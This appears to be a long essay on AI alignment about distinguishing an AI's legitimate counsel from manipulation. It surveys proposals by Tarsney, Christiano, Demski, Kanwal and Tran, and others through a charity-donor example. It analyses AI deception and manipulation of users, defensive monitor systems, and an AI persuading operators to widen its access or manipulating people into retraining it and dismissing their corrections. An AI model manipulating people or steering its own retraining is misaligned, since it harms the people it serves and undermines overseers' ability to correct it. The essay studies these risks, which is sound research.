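This answers much of Byrnes's objection, since the AI can be as persistent as a good teacher. But it gives up something he wants, because an AI that discovered a planned system was dangerous would have to let the system's developers go ahead if they understood the warning but ignored it out of wishful thinking. However, anyone who lets an AI work around people's biases has to trust it to know which of their disagreements with it come from bias.

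The separation is clearest for factual questions where the evidence leaves room for disagreement. Where the evidence is overwhelming, people who fully understand it will usually believe the conclusion, so an AI that aims only at understanding can predict that it will also produce belief. That seems acceptable, because teaching normally works this way. With value questions, it is harder to say what counts as understanding. The donor can repeat that a caged hen can't spread her wings, but after seeing the footage she might say she hadn't understood it before. If the AI counts that change as better understanding, it has a reason to show her the footage, and she will give 80 percent to the hens. If it doesn't, it has decided that what she felt while watching was not part of understanding her question.

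## Can better-informed judgment separate counsel from manipulation?

An AI that aims only at the donor's understanding does not judge which conclusion would be good for her. Designers could let it assess its messages by the conclusion she would reach under better conditions. A message would count as counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved her away from it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on people's idealised values, whereas this proposal uses those values only to limit how the AI may influence people, who still make their own decisions.

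### Tarsney's two definitions

Under Tarsney's endorsement standard, published in Philosophical Studies in 2025, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the recipient's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under the same conditions.

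Under those conditions, the donor has the publicly available information and time to deliberate, but she may still reason badly. Endorsing a choice means judging it appropriate for her actual situation, in which she knows less. A donor who already had all the information would have no reason to spend an evening reading about hens, but she could endorse her less informed self doing so.

Suppose the donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that hens suffer when they can't build nests, and would put it at 70 percent in semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Whether a message that raises it to 99 percent is deceptive depends on how we measure her distance from her better-informed estimate. In percentage points, the message brings her closer, from 40 points away to 29. But Tarsney also suggests using the Kullback-Leibler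 divergence, which heavily penalises misplaced certainty. By that measure her distance rises from 0.34 to 0.78, so the message is deceptive.

For choices, he asks whether the statement leads her to an option that she would regard, in semi-ideal conditions, as worse than the one she would have chosen without the speaker's intervention. As before, the summary passes this test and the footage fails it. Silence can't fail because it is the baseline for the comparison.

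The result also depends on what counts as one statement, since a statement can be any length. Suppose that after the footage and then the argument about what people owe one another, she would end up giving 40 percent, the share she would endorse. The two pass as a single reply, but the footage fails if they are sent separately, even though she sees and hears the same things in the same order.

### Why intent doesn't count

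Neither definition refers to the speaker's intentions. Tarsney points out that a political campaign could use a language model to write personal messages without anyone on its staff knowing that some are misleading. Philosophers also disagree about whether such a model has intentions. Tarsney thinks an AI that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

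He also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate some exaggeration from lawyers and advertisers because we expect it, and because people are similar enough in ability to limit the harm. An AI that adapts its messages to millions of people could do much more damage with the same mild tactics.

Because this definition leaves out intent, an AI that misreads a study and sincerely tells the donor that hens feel no pain has deceived her. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, proposes a narrower definition for strategic deception. The system must have internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false, a desire for the person to believe it, and a belief that its behaviour will bring this about. Berger keeps these requirements weak enough that even a thermostat has simple states of this kind. A longer draft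 of the paper, under the name Thormann (2026), objects that definitions based on behaviour do not consistently separate deception from error, and that skilled deception may look just like honesty from the outside.

The difference between an honest mistake and strategic deception may not matter to someone deciding which messages to correct, because both mislead the donor equally. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an AI. An AI's honest mistakes will probably go in various directions, whereas an AI that deceives strategically will do so when it has something to gain. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the same trade-off for manipulation. A definition that includes intent requires a way to measure it, and one that leaves it out may cover too much.

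### Transparency and defensive systems

Researchers could apply Tarsney's standard directly by comparing what people choose before hearing from an AI, what they choose afterwards, and what they endorse in conditions close to semi-ideal. He estimates that testing a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of each model.

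He would therefore use other AI systems, which he calls defensive systems, to detect misleading statements and add context. If a message told the donor that 94 of every 100 hens in a shed survive the year, the defensive system might add the survival rates for other kinds of housing. Developers could train it by rewarding comments that lead readers to the beliefs and choices that other people reached after sustained inquiry. They would need to collect the results of that inquiry only once for each generation of models. The system could also warn people about models or organisations that often mislead.

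Transparency rules would make this easier. Tarsney suggests that AI-generated text should come with the name of the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full, unedited output. The donor could then discover that a charity had asked the model for a message that would make her feel guilty. Such rules would be easier to enforce while a few companies control the most dangerous models than after anyone can run them.

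Under this approach, which he calls "minimal paternalism", people who read misleading messages also get a reply, and nobody has to ban the messages. The approach relies on people responding reasonably when they have heard both sides.

Tarsney thinks a defensive system could offer some protection even against a more capable AI. Leading someone away from the conclusion she would reach on informed reflection takes more elaborate planning than leading her towards it, which may take only information and time. Misleading her also often requires lies, which the speaker must keep consistent. He notes that Einstein could not persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons, but differences in ability between people may be a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could do. He also accepts that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once or twice. To give defenders an advantage, he would tell them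 everything about the AI they monitor and tell that AI as little as possible about them.

### How capable must the defender be?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, discussed a similar defence online. Dai imagined someone telling an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for a very long time, until he adopted some ideology. Dai asked how Christiano's own AI could tell these conversations from ordinary ones about ethics. He guessed that it would flag anything the other person would be unlikely to say naturally, and worried that people's moral progress would then depend on what such filters predicted people would say.

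Christiano would have the AI look at a message's effects instead of judging whether its sender was malicious. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to work best, an equally sophisticated defender will make the same prediction about that message. The defender could then estimate how far the message would take the reader from idealised deliberation. Christiano thought this comparison would be less clear if idealised deliberation is something people do together, as he suspected.

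Dai asked how an AI would calculate that distance. The attack he feared might depend on a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect unless someone had already worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably answer philosophical questions.

Christiano replied with a simple case. An AI tries to act on the judgment X that a person would reach through idealised deliberation, but it can observe only X′, the judgment she actually reaches. An attacker sends her a message to distort X′. If her AI has all the attacker's information, it can predict the distortion and treat X′ as weaker evidence about X. The attacker then can't expect to move the AI's estimate of X in any particular direction. Christiano acknowledged that this leaves out several complications, including that nobody has defined the idealised process.

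He also considered an attacker who chooses only among things a person might naturally say. Suppose a charity's AI drafts three honest messages to the donor each day and sends the one most favourable to hens. Each draft is equally likely to raise the hens' share by one percentage point or lower it by one. The message she receives lowers the share only if all three drafts would, which happens one time in eight, so the share rises by 0.75 points a day on average. Her own AI could soon flag the pattern as suspicious, because the chance that at least nine messages in ten days raise the share is about 64 percent with selection but only 1 percent without it.

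This works only if her AI knows that unselected messages would be equally likely to push her either way. If most of the good arguments favour hens, an honest correspondent could produce the same pattern. Christiano recognised the problem, but thought it would arise only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know and the reader and her AI don't, or when the AI is meant to defer to a process involving other people. In the scenario he was discussing, people would also put off most moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change. But the donor wants to decide this year, and may need other people's help to work out how much hens should count.

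### Keeping manipulation out of the better conditions

If manipulation can distort the donor's ordinary judgment, it can also distort her judgment in semi-ideal conditions, because the information she gets there includes charity appeals, industry advertising and text written by AIs. Designers could require that nobody manipulate her while she deliberates, but then their definition of manipulation would be circular.

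Tarsney's definition isn't circular as it stands, because its conditions don't mention manipulation. He could add that full information tends to undo manipulation, since a donor who sees the industry's advertising will also see the evidence against it. This is plausible for factual claims but less convincing for the footage, which might keep its effect whatever she read later. Her conclusion could also be path-dependent, varying with the order in which she saw the material.

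Designers could also describe the better conditions as a procedure. For example, both charities could approve the briefing material and choose experts for her to question. This description doesn't mention manipulation, so it avoids the circularity. Designers would still be choosing the procedure because they already thought it fair, but people who disagree about hens might agree that it is fair.

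Neither reply helps with manipulation that happened before she began deliberating. Someone who was taught throughout childhood that animals don't matter may still endorse that view after reading everything available. The standard would then count a message that changed her mind as manipulative, even though it was the teaching that had distorted her judgment.

### More than one informed conclusion

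The standard also needs a conclusion to compare messages with, and deliberation might lead to more than one. Suppose the donor now gives the hens 10 percent, but in semi-ideal conditions might settle on either 25 or 60 percent, depending on how the deliberation went. An AI could call a message counsel if it brings her closer to both figures, and manipulation if it takes her further from both. The summary takes her to 30, which is closer to both, and the argument takes her to zero, which is further from both. The footage takes her to 80, which is closer to 60 but further from 25, so the test can't classify it.

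The test becomes much less useful once she has read the summary and reached 30 percent. Any message that then moves her to another figure between 20 and 90 percent brings her closer to one conclusion and further from the other. Allowing such messages lets the AI steer her almost anywhere in that range, while forbidding them stops it from giving her any further advice that would change her decision.

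A defender could require the AI to preserve the donor's chances of reaching each conclusion. If she would settle on 25 percent half the time and 60 percent the other half, the AI's advice should leave those chances the same. But an AI could meet that condition by tossing a coin and manipulating her into whichever answer came up. To rule this out, designers would also have to restrict how the AI influences her.

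The standard can still rule out messages that go against every conclusion a person might reach on reflection, such as the argument that leaves the donor giving nothing to the hens. The more widely those possible conclusions differ, the fewer messages it can rule out.

### The right conclusion by a hidden route

Covert influence can also pass the test, as the short clip that happened to leave the donor at 40 percent did. A well-judged guilt trip would pass too. Tarsney doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be influenced by it. By the same reasoning, hiding an influence doesn't make it manipulative if it leads someone to do what she would want to do if she were better informed.

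His definition of deception covers some of these cases. Suppose an AI gets her to 40 percent by exaggerating how happy giving will make her. The message is deceptive about her future happiness, even though it isn't manipulative with respect to how much she gives. An AI that had to pass both tests could not give her false beliefs for her own good, but it could still use music or carefully timed guilt if these left her beliefs accurate.

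*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that those cases lack knowing assent to the influence. It argues that someone who knows she is being influenced and meaningfully assents is being persuaded, not manipulated, while someone who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. Designers could therefore require that the donor would endorse the AI's method as well as the result. She might accept a friend's attempt to move her with a sad story but object to an AI that tested a thousand versions of the story on a model of her.

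How the AI influences her also matters for a practical reason: the AI may be wrong about what she would endorse. If it thinks she would endorse 40 percent when she would really endorse 15, the summary at least gives her facts she can question, while a hidden push does not. *Alignment of Language Agents* is similarly cautious and favours making developers aware of such behaviour, even when it may benefit the person.

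### Comparing AI with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as its standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey everyone again. The paper compares how opinions shifted in four of these polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total, with how they shift when people talk to a language model.

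They recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from the polls, covering taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. Each participant rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a model, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4. In the topic discussions, the researchers gave the model only one standing instruction, not to reveal its name or maker, because they wanted to measure its normal behaviour.

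After conversations that lasted ten minutes on average, about 44 percent of those who had discussed the topic said their views had changed. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of it may have occurred because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

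Support for a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after people discussed it with a model as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall differences between the models' effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of the conversation.

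The match is some evidence that these models were not pushing people in the opposite direction from informed discussion. But the match is between average shifts, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose a poll raises everyone's rating by one point, while a model raises half the ratings by three points and lowers the other half by one. The average change is one point in both cases.

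In the experiment, conversations with the models slightly increased the standard deviation of opinions, by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The polls on US politics had reduced it by 0.13. The increase did not differ significantly from the change among people who had discussed travel (p = 0.07). The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that models may agree with users more readily than political opponents would, but did not test this.

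Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could shift people's opinions in the same direction as the polls while using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests and warn developers not to train models to match the polls. They consider zero or negative correlation a cause for concern, but they do not treat perfect correlation as the goal, because a model might give better information than the poll did.

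The comparison also assumes that another random sample would have shifted similarly after deliberating. Organisers had to choose what went into the briefing material. Results can also go out of date, so the researchers left out issues such as immigration. A deliberative poll could show the donor how a group's average support for hen charities changes after informed discussion, but not what she herself would conclude.

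### Conditions on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how a person's preferences change over time. They argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, including with AI, and that preferences come in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. An AI would try to improve a person's well-being while meeting five conditions. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that leaves open how to measure most of its quantities.

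Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. The footage might violate it by making the donor want to give 80 percent at once while her longer-term commitments favour 40. Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not make the beliefs that shape her preferences less accurate on average. This would rule out lying to her about hens, but the AI could still steer her by correcting only one of her two mistaken estimates of what £100 buys.

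Bounded influence compares her preferences with those she would have under a baseline policy. Let $\theta_t$ be her preferences at time $t$, π the AI's policy and π₀ the baseline. The distance between them is

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

This distance must stay below a limit at every step, and its total over time must stay within a budget. With a fixed baseline, the AI could not move her a long way through many small steps, as Harms's one-minute comparison would allow. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as controlling the speed of change, but as written it controls how far she may be from the baseline, so she could move up to the limit in a single day.

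The formula also compares averages. If a message is equally likely to make the donor care much more or much less about hens, her average preference may not change, and the condition will register no influence. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. The tutor baseline would let an AI teach the donor philosophy without counting every change in her preferences against it. But someone has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that minimal intervention is inadequate where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

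When the AI is unsure what she wants, the condition of empowerment under uncertainty requires it to preserve her options. It might suggest that she donate to the hens for one year before promising them a permanent share of her income. Preserving her options protects her from some mistakes even if the AI doesn't know which conclusion is right.

The remaining condition, reflective endorsement, limits how much regret she may feel looking back from the end of the period. Unlike Tarsney's standard, it relies on the preferences she actually has by then, which the AI has helped to form. If the footage changes her preferences so that she is glad she watched it, her approval counts in the AI's favour. Kanwal and Tran accept that once preferences can change, designers need further value judgments about which changes are improvements.

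## Can a person's possible future selves judge the AI's influence?

Kanwal and Tran's last condition relies on the donor's later approval, which successful manipulation would also produce. If whatever share she ends up giving to the hens seems right to her at the time, she will approve of any reply the AI chooses, so asking her afterwards doesn't help anyone choose between replies. Byrnes notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result, and he would rather have people judge an interaction in advance.

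People already consent in advance to being changed when they agree to therapy or coaching that they expect to change them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that such consent turns manipulation into guidance. Another replies that a fair number of clients later feel their coach or therapist manipulated them. A donor who consents in advance is predicting that her later self will be right to welcome the change, so she needs some way to tell when that is likely.

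### When to trust a later opinion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict rule, the reflection principle, under which people should always trust their own future opinions. Let $P_n(x)$ be the probability that the donor gives to a claim x today, and $P_m(x)$ the probability she will give to it at a later time m. Then for any range from a to b,

$$P_n(x \mid P_m(x) \in [a,b]) \in [a,b]$$

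Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives this version in *Legitimate Deliberation*. If the donor learned that she would put the probability of x between 60 and 70 percent next month, she should put it between 60 and 70 percent now. Her present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might have later:

$$P_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\left[P_m(x)\right]$$

Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that hens suffer when they can't build nests. Next month she will read a study that will move her estimate to either 70 percent or 10 percent. She must now think there is a one-in-three chance of moving to 70 percent, according to the principle, because ⅓ × 70 + ⅔ × 10 = 30. If she were certain of ending at 70, she should be at 70 already. Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics" puts a similar condition on an AI's estimate of the right values.

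The donor sometimes has good reason to break the principle. By next year she will have forgotten what she had for lunch yesterday, so she shouldn't defer to her future self about it. She also shouldn't trust opinions that she will form while drunk, exhausted or dreaming, or after someone has gaslit her. Similarly, courts may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk.

Demski extends the principle from beliefs to preferences. Suppose the donor is certain that the footage will convince her that a hen's pain matters as much as a child's. If she trusts that future opinion, she should adopt it now, without watching the footage. If she doesn't, she is treating the footage as something that would impair her judgment, much like wine. People sometimes accept a conclusion before seeing the reasons for it. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but would gladly copy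 it in the same position.

### Trusting only legitimate feedback

Demski calls this kind of trust between any two sets of opinions "endorsement". Roughly, Alice endorses Bob on a question if learning his probability would lead her to adopt it. People can endorse the wrong things, so Demski uses "legitimacy" for the ideal they should endorse, which is actual good reasoning.

*Legitimate Deliberation* lists dozens of features that may make reasoning legitimate. For example, an argument may be valid, rest on a few simple assumptions, and survive attempts to disprove it. The relevant people may have had a chance to object, and whoever made the argument may have had no conclusion in mind beforehand. Demski suspects no simple theory will capture all of this. Another feature is that no similarly legitimate argument supports the opposite conclusion. Honest arguments about hens and children may well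 fail that test, whichever side they support.

An AI should not look for whatever people will endorse most. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 arguments, 990 of them sound and ten with a subtle mistake. The donor rates the sound ones at 9 out of 10 or lower, but she rates the other ten at 10 because their mistakes happen to appeal to her. Choosing at random would give her a sound argument 99 percent of the time, while choosing the argument she will rate highest would always give her a flawed one. Demski suggests "quantilizing" as a partial remedy, which means choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the best. If the AI drew from the top 100 arguments, it would mislead her one time in ten.

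Demski's main proposal concerns how an AI treats its own future opinions. Suppose an AI follows the reflection principle perfectly and counts later, retrained versions of itself as its future self. If it expects people to conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will shut down on Tuesday. This would be a useful kind of corrigibility, but the AI also trusts conclusions it has brought about itself. If it can manipulate people into training it to favour hens, it will count the result as a discovery that hens matter more.

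Demski would therefore train the AI to trust later feedback only as far as it judges that feedback to be legitimate. The earlier example of operations and rehoused flocks shows how this would change the AI's incentives. An AI that asked the donor honestly had an expected score of 5.2, while one that showed her the footage first and believed her answer scored 10. Now suppose the AI regards anything she says after the footage as illegitimate. Her answer then gives it no information, so it still thinks there is a 0.8 chance that operations are right and a 0.2 chance that hens are. The best it can do is pay for the operations, with an expected score of 3.2. This is 2 points lower than if it had asked her honestly, because after manipulating her it can no longer use her answer as evidence.

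This gives the AI a reason of its own not to manipulate her, but only if it understands legitimacy correctly. If it thinks the footage merely informed her, it can expect 10 again. If it wrongly thinks her honest answer is illegitimate, it has a reason to ignore her corrections. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Demski accepts that the training has gone wrong if an AI rejects people's feedback as illegitimate, whether rightly or by mistake.

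Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help people improve it, so that errors shrank over time. Nobody has yet worked out the argument this needs, and Demski accepts that an AI which avoided many methods of manipulation but missed a few could still be catastrophic. One idea for training is to have a fast AI predict what people will think after they revise their opinions in a slower and more trustworthy way. Its trainers would need to know how people's opinions shift, but not which opinions are right. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative" for what people want from an AI, but that it stands for a complicated mixture of wishes.

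### Conflicting ideas of legitimacy

A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* objects that ideas of legitimacy are preferences too, and can conflict like any others. For example, the donor may believe that nobody should judge battery sheds without seeing inside one, and also that nobody should settle a moral question while upset. The footage is legitimate by the first standard but not by the second. She could try to choose between the standards in a legitimate way, but she would then need a standard for that choice too. She may favour first-hand experience if she chooses while standing in a shed, and calm if she chooses at her desk.

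Demski intends legitimacy as a single standard for everyone, so disagreements between people matter as well. The commenter doesn't conclude that the idea is useless. People can use their existing notions of legitimacy to address the conflicts among them, and make gradual choices that seem legitimate at the time. But slightly different versions of this process may lead to different answers, which is a serious problem if legitimacy was supposed to provide the single answer that extrapolation didn't.

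### Letting values change

Some changes of value are welcome, and an AI that protected the donor from all of them would harm her. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, part of a series on value change, argues that people's values are malleable. Her account of legitimacy, a term she borrows from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions, is about how values change. Two people may both come to love jazz, one in a way that seems fine and the other in a way that someone should have prevented. Both end up with the same value, so the difference lies in how they came to hold it. Legitimacy depends partly on whether a person can still change course along the way. The donor could leave the hen sanctuary after a week if she disliked what it was doing to her, but she has no such chance with footage that is certain to work.

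An AI can also obstruct legitimate change without trying to persuade anyone. When people measure what they value, they tend to attend to the measure and stop noticing what it leaves out. A school that judges its pupils by their grades may notice their curiosity less, and so miss the evidence that grades were a poor measure. Suppose the donor tells the AI that she cares about lives saved per pound, and it ranks every charity accordingly. It will do this more thoroughly than a human adviser, who might mention something that didn't fit. She may then never come across the charity that would have taught her to care about something else. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* warns against forestalling legitimate change, which includes this kind of harm.

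One reply to Ammann is that people's basic values are the ones they do not want to change. On this view, a change that looks legitimate is a change in the means to those values. The donor's wish to keep learning about animals could itself be a basic value that determines how her other values may change. An AI should find out what her basic values are and never alter them.

That would make the rule much simpler if anyone could say which of her values were basic. But even a defender of the reply admits that people aren't coherent enough for this. They are often confused about their values and don't distinguish well between ends and means. Before she saw the footage, the donor might have listed "children matter more than animals" among the values she never wanted to lose. An AI that took her at her word would have to protect that value, even if she would later have been right to give it up.

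### A chain of future selves

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketch a way to avoid subtle manipulation without having to recognise it. They start with an AI that guards a diamond. It chooses its plans by predicting what a camera will show, so it might choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. They want to train the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. They do not claim to know how, but the report's appendices consider what people could do if they succeeded.

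The honest answers would be "narrow", covering only questions that already make sense to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer. Suppose a tiny machine in a hollowed-out part of Bob's brain makes him say that Paris is the capital of France. The AI must not claim that he said it because he learned it in school. But if tiny machines nudge Bob into saying "7" when someone asks him for a random number, the AI may call that chance. The donor could therefore find out whether the footage was fake, but if it influenced her in a way she couldn't understand, the AI might not be able to tell her so.

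Christiano and colleagues use these answers in a procedure they call indirect normativity. The donor considers the futures that the AI's possible actions would lead to, and picks the version of herself tomorrow whom she would most trust to make decisions. She can judge this without working out the long-run consequences. For example, she will probably prefer a self who has eaten to one who has missed a meal, and she can ask the AI whether the person who looks well really is. Call the self she picks $H_1$. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick in turn, and continues in the same way:

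$$H_1 \rightarrow H_2 \rightarrow H_3 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow H_{\text{limit}}$$

It then takes the action it predicts $H_{\text{limit}}$ would like best. Any of these selves can also hand over to someone else, such as a wiser friend. Each self decides who should judge next, whereas Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions specify what the judge knows.

Later selves may understand questions that the donor can't yet assess. The AI mainly needs to keep people safe and acquire resources and influence for them to use once they have decided what they want, so it doesn't need to predict the later selves' answers in detail. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy and that people are willing to wait and can think reasonably well.

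A long chain also gives small mistakes many chances to matter. If each daily handover had a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong unnoticed, about 31 percent of chains would have gone wrong within ten years. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of risk is unavoidable, because people already depend on each day's self to choose well for the next. That defence is reasonable if the AI leaves the risk unchanged, but weaker if AI brings people many more influences that they don't understand.

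### Asking the selves who never saw it

The chain doesn't stop manipulation if every handover looks fine. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows the donor a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She has stayed healthy and thoughtful, and she can find nothing wrong with how she reached her decision. If the AI consults only this future self, it will conclude that the advertisement did her good.

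Christiano and colleagues would also consult the people she might have become. Before she saw the advertisement, she had no strong preference about which of many advertisements she watched. Nearly all the selves who would have watched a different one think the paperclip outcome is bad. They can judge this without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay summarises the proposal as a rule that the AI takes an action only if a person's long-term future selves, across all the actions it could have taken, like that action in aggregate. Most of these future selves can ask the AI what would have happened if she had seen an advertisement. The AI answers honestly that the world would be full of paperclips. They hate the idea, so the AI doesn't show her the advertisement.

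In a simplified form, let $u_b(a)$ be how much she would like action $a$ if the AI had in fact taken action $b$, and let $w(b)$ be the weight given to the self who results from $b$. The AI then scores each action by

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_b w(b)\,u_b(a)$$

Approval after the fact uses only $u_a(a)$, the opinion of the self that the action produced.

The donor's four possible replies show the difference. Suppose each future self thinks the share she gives is right, and takes off one point for each percentage point an outcome differs from that share. The table leaves out the chain and gives the four selves equal weight.

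| Reply | Share for hens | Points lost, judged by the self it produces | Average points lost, judged by all four selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Summary | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Argument | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Footage | 80 | 0 | 50 |

Approval after the fact can't distinguish between the replies, but the four selves together clearly reject the footage and are tied between silence and the summary. If they object to large misses much more than small ones, so that each loss is squared, the summary wins with an average squared loss of 950, against 1,350 for silence. Carroll and colleagues' objective, ParetoUD, would let any one of these selves veto the summary. The self who wants to give nothing would veto it, because 30 percent is further from her view than 10 percent.

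This approach also removes an incentive for the AI to make people easy to please. Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI may find it much easier to manipulate people into being delighted with their situation than to acquire useful resources for them. If people in other possible futures do the judging, the AI can't get a better evaluation for one future by making its inhabitants easily satisfied. But the judges must understand the future they are judging. If it is so strange that they can only rely on reports from the people who live there, manipulated people will again be approving of their own manipulation. The judges may also favour their own future.

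### How the weights decide the result

The commenter on Byrnes's essay then considers a harder case, in which the AI can choose among many experiences that would change someone's values. The original example is about cats and dogs, but it works equally well for the donor. She starts at 0 on a scale of how much she cares about animals compared with humans. The t-th experience moves her by $1/2^t$ in either direction, so early influences matter most, as in the earlier calculation about the order of arguments. An AI that chose every experience could bring her arbitrarily close to +1 or −1.

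If both directions are equally likely at each step, the possible selves spread out evenly. After three steps there are eight of them, at

$$-\tfrac78,\ -\tfrac58,\ -\tfrac38,\ -\tfrac18,\ +\tfrac18,\ +\tfrac38,\ +\tfrac58,\ +\tfrac78$$

With more steps, the possible future selves fill the range from −1 to +1, and their average stays at 0. Suppose each self's loss from an outcome z is the square of its distance from her own position. The average loss approaches $z^2 + \tfrac13$, which is smallest when z is 0. The AI should therefore leave the donor where she is, even though it could have moved her far and made her glad of it.

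The result depends on there being matching experiences in both directions. Now suppose there is one powerful experience, worth +1, and nothing that would move her the other way. If "has the experience at some point" and "never has it" get equal weight, the average is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

She should then move halfway. But equal weighting is only one natural choice, as the commenter recognises. If arranging the experience would take something complicated and strange, the experience might get a weight of 0.1, and she should move only to 0.1. If preventing it would take something complicated and strange, it might get a weight of 0.9, and she should move to 0.9. The experience would teach her the same thing in all three cases. Also, neither of her possible selves holds the average view, since one is at 0 and the other at 1.

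How designers count actions can make a similar difference. If the AI could show the donor any of four slightly different edits of the footage, each leading her to give 80 percent, she would have seven possible selves instead of four. With equal weights and the original scoring, the average loss would be 29 points for the footage and 36 for the summary, so the footage would win. Designers could count the edits as one action, but they would need a rule for which differences between actions matter.

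Averaging also discounts a rare insight much as it discounts a rare manipulation. A year at the sanctuary might help the donor see what matters about hens, but if few of her possible selves go there, the others will outvote those who do. Christiano and colleagues raise a related problem. Suppose people stay sane in only one kind of atmosphere and slowly lose their minds in all the others. An AI that averaged over every atmosphere it could imagine might conclude that going mad was the right result of deliberation.

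Their answer is to let good reasons override the average. The AI would favour conditions like those in which people have lived and reasoned until now, rather than whatever would happen by default, because the default might include a skilled manipulator's plans. This helps with the atmosphere but is harder to apply to the donor. People have long lived near farm animals, but they have not usually watched footage from battery sheds, and it isn't obvious which of those facts should count.

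Another comment on Byrnes's essay suggests that aggregation overcomes path dependence because it includes only the paths that should count. A person's values would determine which futures count, and those futures would help determine her values, until the two agreed. This makes the circularity explicit but may not remove it. If the donor starts by trusting selves who have visited the sanctuary, they may tell her to trust others who have visited it. Selves who have visited the children's ward may likewise recommend each other, so both groups could be fully self-consistent.

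Other people's plans make the calculation even harder. To protect the donor from the fundraiser who wants to shame her into giving, the AI has to consider calls the fundraiser might have made but didn't. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI could answer questions about such alternatives, even if it answered ordinary questions honestly. The AI might know only in general terms that someone was trying to influence her.

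They present all this as their best guess and expect it to need much more work. The commenter who worked through the cases recalls that Lukas Finnveden, and perhaps Eric Neyman, later thought about it further, and that Finnveden came to think the problem was harder and the sketch would not be enough. The commenter doesn't give Finnveden's reasons.

The commenter also guesses that the method would produce terrible results for extremely capable AI if people only ever handed decisions to future humans. But the commenter is optimistic about using it in practice, because a person could choose an aligned AI as her "future self" before the method broke down. The donor would then have to recognise a trustworthy AI, and she could still get this wrong if an AI had influenced her choice.

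## Would a more capable AI still respect the concept of manipulation?

The donor could safely trust an AI only if it kept avoiding manipulation as it came to understand her better. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes doubts that an AI would do this. He argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a false view of the human will, and that an AI with a more accurate view may stop using the idea when it plans.

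Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, discusses hypothetical AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, guided by a reward function that programmers write. He repeatedly declines to say whether his conclusions apply to language models. Those models learn first from human writing, which often shows people accusing one another of manipulation, so they may pick up the concept more easily.

### A will without causes

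When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. We say that she wants it, and we usually stop explaining there. According to Byrnes, people think of their own will in the same way, as a source of action that has no cause itself. Explanations of why they want something then seem to threaten their will. Someone who learns that her empty stomach is releasing ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, may feel that the hormone is partly controlling her.

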